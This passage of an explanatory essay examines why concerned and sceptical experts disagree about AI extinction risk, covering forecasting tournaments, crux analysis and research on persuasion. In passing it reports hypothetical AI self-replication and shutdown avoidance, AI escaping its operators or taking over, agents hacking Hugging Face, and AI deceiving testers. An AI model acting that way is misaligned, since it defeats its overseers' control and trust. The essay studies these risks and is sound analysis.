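Finally, Bensinger thinks many people treat extinction as something abstract, like an event in a novel, and so discuss it more calmly than they would a child's illness. That would explain how someone can put the probability of extinction at 10% without feeling any emotion about it.

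Only the point about familiar systems is directly about how high an estimate should be. The others are mostly about how people act or feel once they have an estimate. Bensinger is very concerned about AI himself, and his list describes the unconcerned as people making mistakes. A sceptic would describe the same differences another way, for instance by calling it sensible to rely on experience with real systems.

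A commenter on Bensinger's post argued, roughly, that the two sides differ mainly in how far they trust abstract arguments when there is little direct evidence. On this view, many machine-learning researchers doubt that such arguments tell them much, so they never seriously consider extinction as an outcome. They will write a number on a survey, but it doesn't represent a settled belief. If so, there is no gap between their beliefs and their behaviour for Bensinger to explain.

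One of the two engineers at the dam might calculate from the chemistry of the concrete that the dam will crack. The other might reply that it has stood for 60 years and that dams of the same design are still standing. They could agree about every measurement and still give very different estimates.

Some of the podcast arguments fit the commenter's account. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed warnings of extinction as untestable speculation, while Yudkowsky described step by step how an AI might escape its operators. Truong and colleagues say this was partly a dispute about what counts as evidence. They acknowledge that their categories don't separate disputes about evidence from disputes about AI itself, so disputes about evidence may be more common than the table suggests.

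The researchers also found that both sides used about the same mix of premises, after accounting for topic. If sceptics relied on data and concerned people on theory, we might expect optimistic guests to use more factual premises and fewer causal ones. The result is only weak evidence against the commenter, because the analysis covered every AI topic and a "factual" premise could be a bare assertion.

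### Whether trust in theory is part of temperament

Trust in abstract argument could itself be a lasting trait. Some people enjoy following a chain of reasoning to a strange conclusion, while others suspect a mistake as soon as the conclusion looks strange. If this difference affects how people judge arguments about AI, temperament would still help explain the disagreement, though not through anxiety, because how much someone trusts theory need not depend on how anxious they are.

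There are hints that some people are more disposed than others to trust abstract argument. Effective altruists score high on enjoying difficult thinking, and the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey scored above the general population on openness. The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks differed over how far to trust theory, as well as over the pace of change. But nobody in these studies measured trust in abstract argument and compared it with p(doom).

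Training could produce the same difference. Field links the two camps to the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and their current problems, while those who take the philosophical approach think about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments. As this distinction would suggest, Field's most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. People may learn these habits of thought from their discipline, or choose a discipline that suits the ones they already have.

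A simple calculation shows how much trust in theory could matter. Suppose that an abstract argument would make the chance of catastrophe 50% if it is sound, while precedent alone suggests 0.1%. A person who thinks the argument has a probability t of being sound should combine the two:

p(doom) = t × 50% + (1 − t) × 0.1%

| Chance that the argument is sound | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% |
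| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.04% | 0.12% |

Someone fairly trusting of theory could therefore have an estimate four times as high as someone fairly wary of it. But to reach the 0.12% typical of the sceptics in the eight-week debate, a person would have to be 99.96% sure that the argument fails. General wariness of theory doesn't justify that much confidence without a specific objection, such as LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Alternatively, as the commenter suggests, the person may never have given the argument any weight and may have based the estimate almost entirely on precedent.

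People can also have reasons to distrust theory. Ben Garfinkel noticed, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to put the chance of disaster at around 10% when first hearing of an existential risk. If that figure is accurate, about nine in ten of the risks that researchers later settle will turn out to be false alarms. People will stop thinking about those, but will still put the risks that nobody can analyse at 10%.

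A sceptic who has watched many such worries disappear may reasonably suspect that AI risk will disappear too. But most of these worries would disappear even if every first estimate of 10% was correct, and one in ten of the remaining dangers would then be real. To show that 10% is too high for AI, the sceptic would need evidence that first estimates of this kind usually overstate the danger, or an objection to the argument about AI itself.

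## What happened when sceptics and concerned experts argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice brought sceptics and concerned experts together, and most of the disagreement remained both times. Unlike surveys and interviews, these exchanges gave each side time to reply to the other.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Some participants were experts on AI or another danger, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

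The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

Some readers blamed the format. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One blogger noticed that team discussion seemed to decline over the months.

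### The 2023 study

The institute then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of argument in April and May 2023. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers began recruiting this group through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

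The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55%, partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely.

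The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. The rest of the argument took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

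| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. In log-odds, the gap shrank by about 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3.

Even these figures overstate the effect of the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how the public and governments were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and officials were taking the risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

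Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The two sides had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They disagreed about matters that go beyond AI.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics wrote that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptical side. Both groups' arguments for concern included rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

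Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main problem. They call the evidence for this "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and participants who can repeat an argument may still not see why anyone finds it convincing.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' version of the concerned case left out this claim, although it is the mirror image of their own main argument.

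A concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, explained the difference. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong and multiply their probabilities, so four things with a 20% chance each give a risk of 0.16%. Concerned people tend to list the things that must go right, so three things with a 90% chance each give humanity a 73% chance of survival, and the risk is 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people can arrive near the two groups' medians without any step that looks extreme. Much of the disagreement lies in how people set out the problem.

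### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. Nearly all the questions were about events by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

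A good crux must have a real chance of happening and a large effect on the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a score called value of information, which measures how much accuracy a forecaster expects to gain on the main question by learning the answer to the crux. They measured accuracy by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

If a forecaster's estimate moves from p to q, the expected gain, judged by the new estimate, is:

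D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 28%.

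1. Her estimate if it doesn't happen has to be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%. Otherwise her two possible future estimates would not average out to the 20% she gives now.
2. The gain from a yes is 0.28 log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 log(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797.
3. The gain from a no is 0.157 log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 log(0.843/0.80) = 0.00267.
4. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

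Alice would gain the most from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That gain is −(0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8), or 0.217. Her question is worth about 2% of that, even though it concerns one of the most alarming things an AI could do by 2030.

Most of the real cruxes scored lower than Alice's. People differed over which questions mattered, so each person's own best question scored higher. It was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

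Among questions that would be settled by 2030, each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The second question had no value as a crux for the median sceptic. One sceptic wrote that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their estimates would not be a reason to follow them.

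This could be group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence. If people whose judgement I trust become much more worried, they have probably learned something that would worry me too.

### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

A question may be informative to both sides without bringing their views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each answer would reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

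The best question was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. This question was the strongest crux for 49 of the pairs. The table shows the middle-ranked pair under their aliases.

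| | Chance of a yes | Estimate now | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. A no would narrow it. The researchers combined the two people's forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, which makes the average gap afterwards about 21.7 points. On their own measure of disagreement, based on log scores, the reduction is 5.35%. (They also give the remaining gap as 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original one.)

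This number is small partly because a person with consistent beliefs can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If Yael expected, on average, to be less worried in 2030, Yael should be less worried now. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability of a yes, Yael's two possible estimates average 22.9%, the same as Yael's starting estimate. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because it gives some weight to the opinion of Blake, who thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does.

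One sceptic discovered this principle during the study. They told the others there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their own forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The sceptic then realised that the forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

The sceptics' very low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1% or higher. The median sceptic said that a yes from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned group lowering their estimates if nothing happens.

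Rosenberg and colleagues add that 2030 may be too early to learn much about 2100, and that better cruxes may exist. They didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, so 5% is the effect of one answer and not of everything people will learn by 2030.

People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned person may picture an AI defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that only technically qualifies. Their answers in advance might then be very different, even if they would react in the same way to the same event.

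### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow and how soon.

The researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of more than half the world's population, or a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

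| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole period, the sceptics gave such an outcome a 30% chance and the concerned experts gave it 40%. The concerned experts expected nearly all of the danger to fall in this century, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries. Each figure in the table is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

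Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Sceptics argued that the last few tasks would be hard to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They put the chance of that decision by 2100 at 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%.

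Anxiety does not easily explain a disagreement about timing. These sceptics thought there was nearly a one-in-three chance that AI would eventually do enormous harm, whereas a calm person might be expected to think that things will turn out well. Several of them objected to being called sceptics, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The forecasts of good outcomes fit the anxiety explanation even less well. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 people would have powerful AI and a typical well-being above 8 out of 10, with no great loss of population. The median estimate was 38% in the concerned group and 13.5% among the sceptics. The concerned group was therefore more hopeful about the best outcome as well as more worried about the worst. General gloom would have lowered their estimate for the good outcome, whereas a belief that AI will change the world enormously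 within decades would raise their estimates for both.

The agreement over a thousand years covers outcomes much milder than extinction, and nobody has a record of predicting events centuries ahead. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was still 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned experts.

### Disagreements that go beyond AI

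Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would disappear within decades. The concerned experts noted that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and found it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

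The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a difference of worldview, but readers of the institute's summary objected. One said that calling it a worldview requires knowing whether the concerned trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, it might be special pleading. Another thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument with several steps to explain why it will come.

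A third reader accepted this explanation but thought it did not help the concerned experts' case. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence against such an argument. The reader added that AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster had little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

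The strength of this evidence depends on whether people who forecast ordinary events well also judge AI well. In one large study of superforecasters, questions were open for an average of 214 days. Their records show that they weigh evidence well when they soon find out whether they were right. That is a reason to take their views on AI seriously, but an equally good record on questions about new technology would be a stronger one.

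### What the organisers noticed about personality

Rosenberg and colleagues say that the participants' beliefs may depend on knowledge, professional training, personality and social incentives. The organisers noticed that the sceptics tended to spend longer on each question, meet deadlines more often and communicate more by email, and suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group might score higher on openness to experience.

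Neither suggestion is about anxiety, and neither trait was measured, because nobody gave the participants a personality questionnaire. The sceptics' diligence may also have come from how the organisers chose them. Nine of the 11 had become superforecasters by working carefully through many questions, and the organisers had picked them from the tournament partly for the quality of their explanations. A group of concerned superforecasters might have met their deadlines just as reliably.

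The disagreement that remained after eight weeks doesn't show that temperament was responsible, because it could also be due to differences in training, in whom participants trusted or in what they thought normally happens. If participants had filled in a trait anxiety questionnaire at the start, the study could have tested whether the calmer members of each group gave lower estimates, though with 22 people it could have detected only a very strong link.

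### Limits of the study

With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer. The researchers redrew their samples at random to test how much chance had affected the ranking of cruxes. A few leading questions stayed near the top, but the order of many others was mostly due to chance.

The concerned experts came largely through one network, the staff of Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community around it. They may have teachers, friends and favourite arguments in common that other worried researchers don't share. The organisers also chose both groups because their estimates were far apart, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. People with views in between, who might have been easier to persuade, did not take part.

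The failure to converge is harder to interpret because the sceptics spent more than twice as long as the concerned and had extra reading and question sessions on the case for AI risk. That case therefore got a better hearing than the sceptical arguments did. The sceptics moved strikingly little, but the study provides less evidence about how the concerned would respond to an equally thorough course in scepticism. Many of them may already have known the sceptics' arguments.

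The conditional forecasts may be the weakest part. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their median if the disasters didn't happen. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants also seemed to misjudge what would change their minds. Concerned forecasters often expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet several lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention.

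Scientists who run experiments with their opponents don't always agree afterwards either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars reported some change of belief in about 34% of answers, reported none in 24% and said it was complicated in 41%. Those scholars had new data to argue about, whereas the AI participants had mostly each other's opinions and disagreed about an event decades away.

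### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

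Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. According to an AI-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. This comparison somewhat favours the experts because it leaves out predicted advances that didn't happen. But the pattern is the same for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

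This mistake is relevant to the sceptics' low estimates because many of them argued that 2100 was too soon for an AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. One said that their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. If the harm that the median sceptic expected between 2100 and 2200 came before 2100, the 7.6% chance of a very bad outcome this century would rise to roughly 20%, much closer to the concerned group's 35%. However, faster progress doesn't show that AI will have dangerous goals, and people who predict its speed correctly could still be wrong about its effects.

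One crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned participants 10%. Neither group thought it would matter much to the risk. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' median hardly changed.

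The question about METR runs until the end of 2030. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face would not settle it, because an evaluator has to find all three abilities. If an evaluator did find them, people might dispute the result as LeCun did with that incident, by blaming the sandboxes. The wording also leaves room for dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found the conditions confusing and noted that, on one interpretation, one of them would be much harder than the rest for a model built to run on specialised servers.

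Another crux was whether AI would forecast better than a team of superforecasters by 2030. The concerned experts gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the margins could have been due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, AI was approaching the combined forecast of ordinary users on the website Metaculus but was still far behind the site's professionals. Stronger models have come out since.

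In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat their benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did.

That survey was part of a newer project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* introduced the eighth round. That round repeated, for the first time, a question from the first round in summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

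Asking questions like this repeatedly could show before 2030 whether superforecasters are becoming more worried, which was the sceptics' best crux. A question about society in 2040 only partly substitutes for one about extinction by 2100, because someone could expect AI to transform the economy within 15 years and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

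## How to argue across the divide

A conversation between a concerned person and a sceptic can go well even if neither changes their estimate of the risk, because they may understand each other better or become more willing to talk again. Researchers have tested ways to improve both outcomes and ways to change people's minds, but nearly all the experiments were about subjects other than AI risk, such as vaccines, immigration and conspiracy theories. Researchers usually report effect sizes in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

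### Understanding each other

Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) found in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* that 84% of survey respondents would rather write than speak when they expect a disagreement. Their experiments suggest that this preference is a mistake. They paired people who disagreed about subjects such as legalising drugs or paying reparations for slavery, and randomly assigned each pair to speak or write. The speakers reported more understanding (by 0.45 standard deviations) and less conflict (by 0.23), and their attitudes moved slightly further towards their partner's (by 0.15). Adding video to a voice call brought no clear benefit.

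People can feel they understand someone and be wrong, so on one campus Bevis and colleagues asked participants to guess their partner's position. Those who had spoken to their partner guessed more accurately than those who had written. Part of the advantage seems to come from the words people choose when they speak, because observers who only read the transcripts also saw more understanding in the spoken conversations.

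Much of the argument about AI risk takes place in posts, papers and comment threads, and even the eight-week collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts was mostly on a forum. Writing is still better than talking for checking a long argument or a calculation, so two people might talk first and then write down where they disagree.

People also hold false beliefs about what their opponents think, and correcting those beliefs can help. In 2022, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that Americans greatly overestimated how much supporters of the rival party approved of political violence. Giving people the true figures reduced their own support for violence by about a third. In a further experiment, the correction still had some effect a month later.

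Nobody seems to have tried this with AI risk, although there are mistakes to correct. Concerned people may assume that sceptics consider the danger imaginary, but one sceptic in the eight-week study called 1% a high risk. Sceptics may assume that concerned people are gloomy about everything AI will do, but the concerned group in that study was more hopeful than the sceptics about a very good outcome.

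### Willingness to keep talking

Conversational receptiveness means using words that show a person is thinking seriously about an opposing view. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) introduced a computer program that measures it in text. When government executives discussed divisive policies, their partners thought the more receptive executives would make better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict their partners' judgments, so people may be poor judges of how open they sound. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively also received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

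A receptive speaker acknowledges what the other person has said ("I understand that..."), points out where they agree, and uses words such as "perhaps" and "sometimes". They avoid "don't" and "can't" where a positive phrase would do, and leave out "just" and "simply", which can make a view sound trivial. The program also counts words such as "because" against a writer, but so slightly that nobody needs to leave out their reasons.

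*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports a larger test, in which 729 Americans replied to a political opponent, about half of them after training in the technique. The researchers then showed each reply to about three people who shared the opponent's politics. The program scored the trained writers' language 1.44 standard deviations higher for receptiveness, so a randomly chosen trained writer would sound more receptive than an untrained one about 85 times in 100. The people who answered the trained writers also became more receptive without any training, but only by 0.31 standard deviations.

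Readers also rated how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable the writers were, and whether they would want to interact with them again. On a scale from 1 to 5, the trained writers averaged 3.07 and the others 2.52. Ratings of other people who shared the writer's politics hardly changed, rising from 2.17 to 2.25. A sceptic who writes a considerate reply may therefore improve a reader's opinion of them without much changing the reader's opinion of sceptics in general. The experiment measured language and opinions of people, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about policy.

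When government executives argued in pairs, the partner who began as less receptive became more receptive, while the other stayed about the same. In these pairs, the less receptive partner didn't take advantage of this politeness.

Receptive language also doesn't seem to make an argument less persuasive. In Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023), *Beyond persuasion*, supporters of COVID-19 vaccines tried to reach hesitant people. Supporters who had learned to use receptive language were as persuasive as those told to be as persuasive as possible, and readers found them more reasonable. People's willingness to discuss vaccines with an opponent rose by 50% when they learned the technique and heard that the opponent had learned it too. Two people who plan to argue about AI could get some of this benefit by agreeing on a few rules beforehand.

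Asking questions can help as well. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of research on persuasion, describes an experiment in which people asked an online opponent to explain a point further. The opponents liked them more, were more willing to talk to them again and became more receptive themselves. The review also cites evidence that people who admit they have changed their minds are more likely to persuade the other person. A concerned person who admits that a sceptic was right about one incident may be more persuasive about the next.

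### Changing someone's view

Exchanging personal stories can change attitudes for months, but only slightly. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe three experiments in which canvassers spoke to 6,869 American voters in all. The first was about unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers knocked on doors in Tennessee and California and had one of three conversations, which the researchers had assigned at random:

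- In the full version, they asked for the voter's view and listened without judging it. They told a story about an immigrant they knew and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They then corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments.
- In the short version, they left out the stories but kept the corrections and arguments.
- In the comparison version, they briefly discussed an unrelated subject.

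Over the following months, the full version improved attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. Voters who received it strongly supported an average of 33% of pro-immigrant policies, compared with 29% in the comparison group. Arguments alone had an effect of 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. In the later experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and, for telephone conversations, 0.04.

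These averages include people who opened the door but refused to talk. Among those who began the conversation about immigration, the effect of the full version was about 0.12. The full version averaged 11 minutes and the short one five, so the extra time may have contributed, although longer conversations were no more effective in the second experiment.

Kalla and Broockman think that people resist arguments partly because conceding means admitting a mistake, and that stories and nonjudgmental listening make that admission less threatening. Their later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), supports the value of hearing about another person's experiences.

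Facts had a much larger effect on people who believed in conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they found convincing and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied with evidence against each person's particular reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

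*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the dialogues worked by changing one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 American adults. The dialogues still worked when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. They also worked when the AI tried to inform people rather than persuade them, and even when it sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Only telling the AI not to use facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially.

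Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect did not depend on people trusting a machine more than a person. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. Someone who opens a conversation about AI by accusing the other side of greed or paranoia may likewise lead listeners to discount good evidence.

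The two original conspiracy experiments had effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, roughly ten times those of the doorstep conversations. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of facts, because Costello and colleagues tested volunteers on the exact claim they had just discussed, while Kalla and Broockman surveyed voters about a range of policies and feelings, often months later. The topics also differed, since a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, while attitudes to immigrants depend partly on values and sympathy.

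An estimate of AI risk is also a claim about facts, and tailored evidence should be most useful for the parts of the argument that people can check, such as whether AI systems have deceived their testers. Plenty of evidence exists against most popular conspiracy theories, but nobody has evidence of that quality about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A concerned person's account of how they came to worry may help a sceptic understand them, but a vivid story about extinction can make extinction seem more likely without adding any evidence.

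Changing one belief also doesn't make someone a better judge of the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in false information but did not lastingly improve their ability to recognise it. Someone who drops a bad argument about AI after seeing the evidence may accept a similar one a week later.

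### Conversations and warnings about AI

A few studies have tested whether talking about AI risk changes anyone's mind. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented arguments that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. The researchers said whether they found the arguments valid and why.

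Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. If all the researchers who weren't contacted or didn't reply had said no, 43% of the 97 would still have reported a lasting effect.

These figures are encouraging for a single conversation, but they are weak evidence of how far beliefs moved. The follow-up question allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who had become more sceptical could also have said yes. Some may have said yes to please an interviewer they had liked. There was also no comparison group, and other events could have changed researchers' views during those months.

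It was hard to predict who would be affected. Neither finding the arguments valid nor expecting powerful AI soon predicted it well. Those who said during the interview that they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49). But none of the researchers who did something new at work had said in the interview that they wanted to work on alignment. Someone who declines an invitation to join the field may still have taken the argument seriously.

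The Harvard event where Soares spoke shifted newcomers' views most and also made them more confident. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kestin and Soares found that average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 across the audience, and by 0.80 among people who had known only a little about the subject. Afterwards, newcomers also gave higher estimates of the risk than more experienced people did. Because they became both more worried and more certain in only an hour, newcomers should probably hear an equally good speaker from the other side before they settle on an estimate.

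Some sceptics object to such events because they think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into two premises, that the talk has certain effects and that those effects draw attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this happens to individual readers in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits.

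The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater worry. This is good evidence that a concerned person can raise the subject without making listeners indifferent to bias or job losses. It doesn't settle the whole objection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about extinction might still affect which problems governments regulate and which research gets funding.

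### Double crux and the Ideological Turing Test

Double crux is a method for finding out what a disagreement depends on. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which Valentine co-founded. Each person looks for their cruxes, the beliefs their position depends on. They then try to find a crux they share but disagree about, and discuss that instead of the original question.

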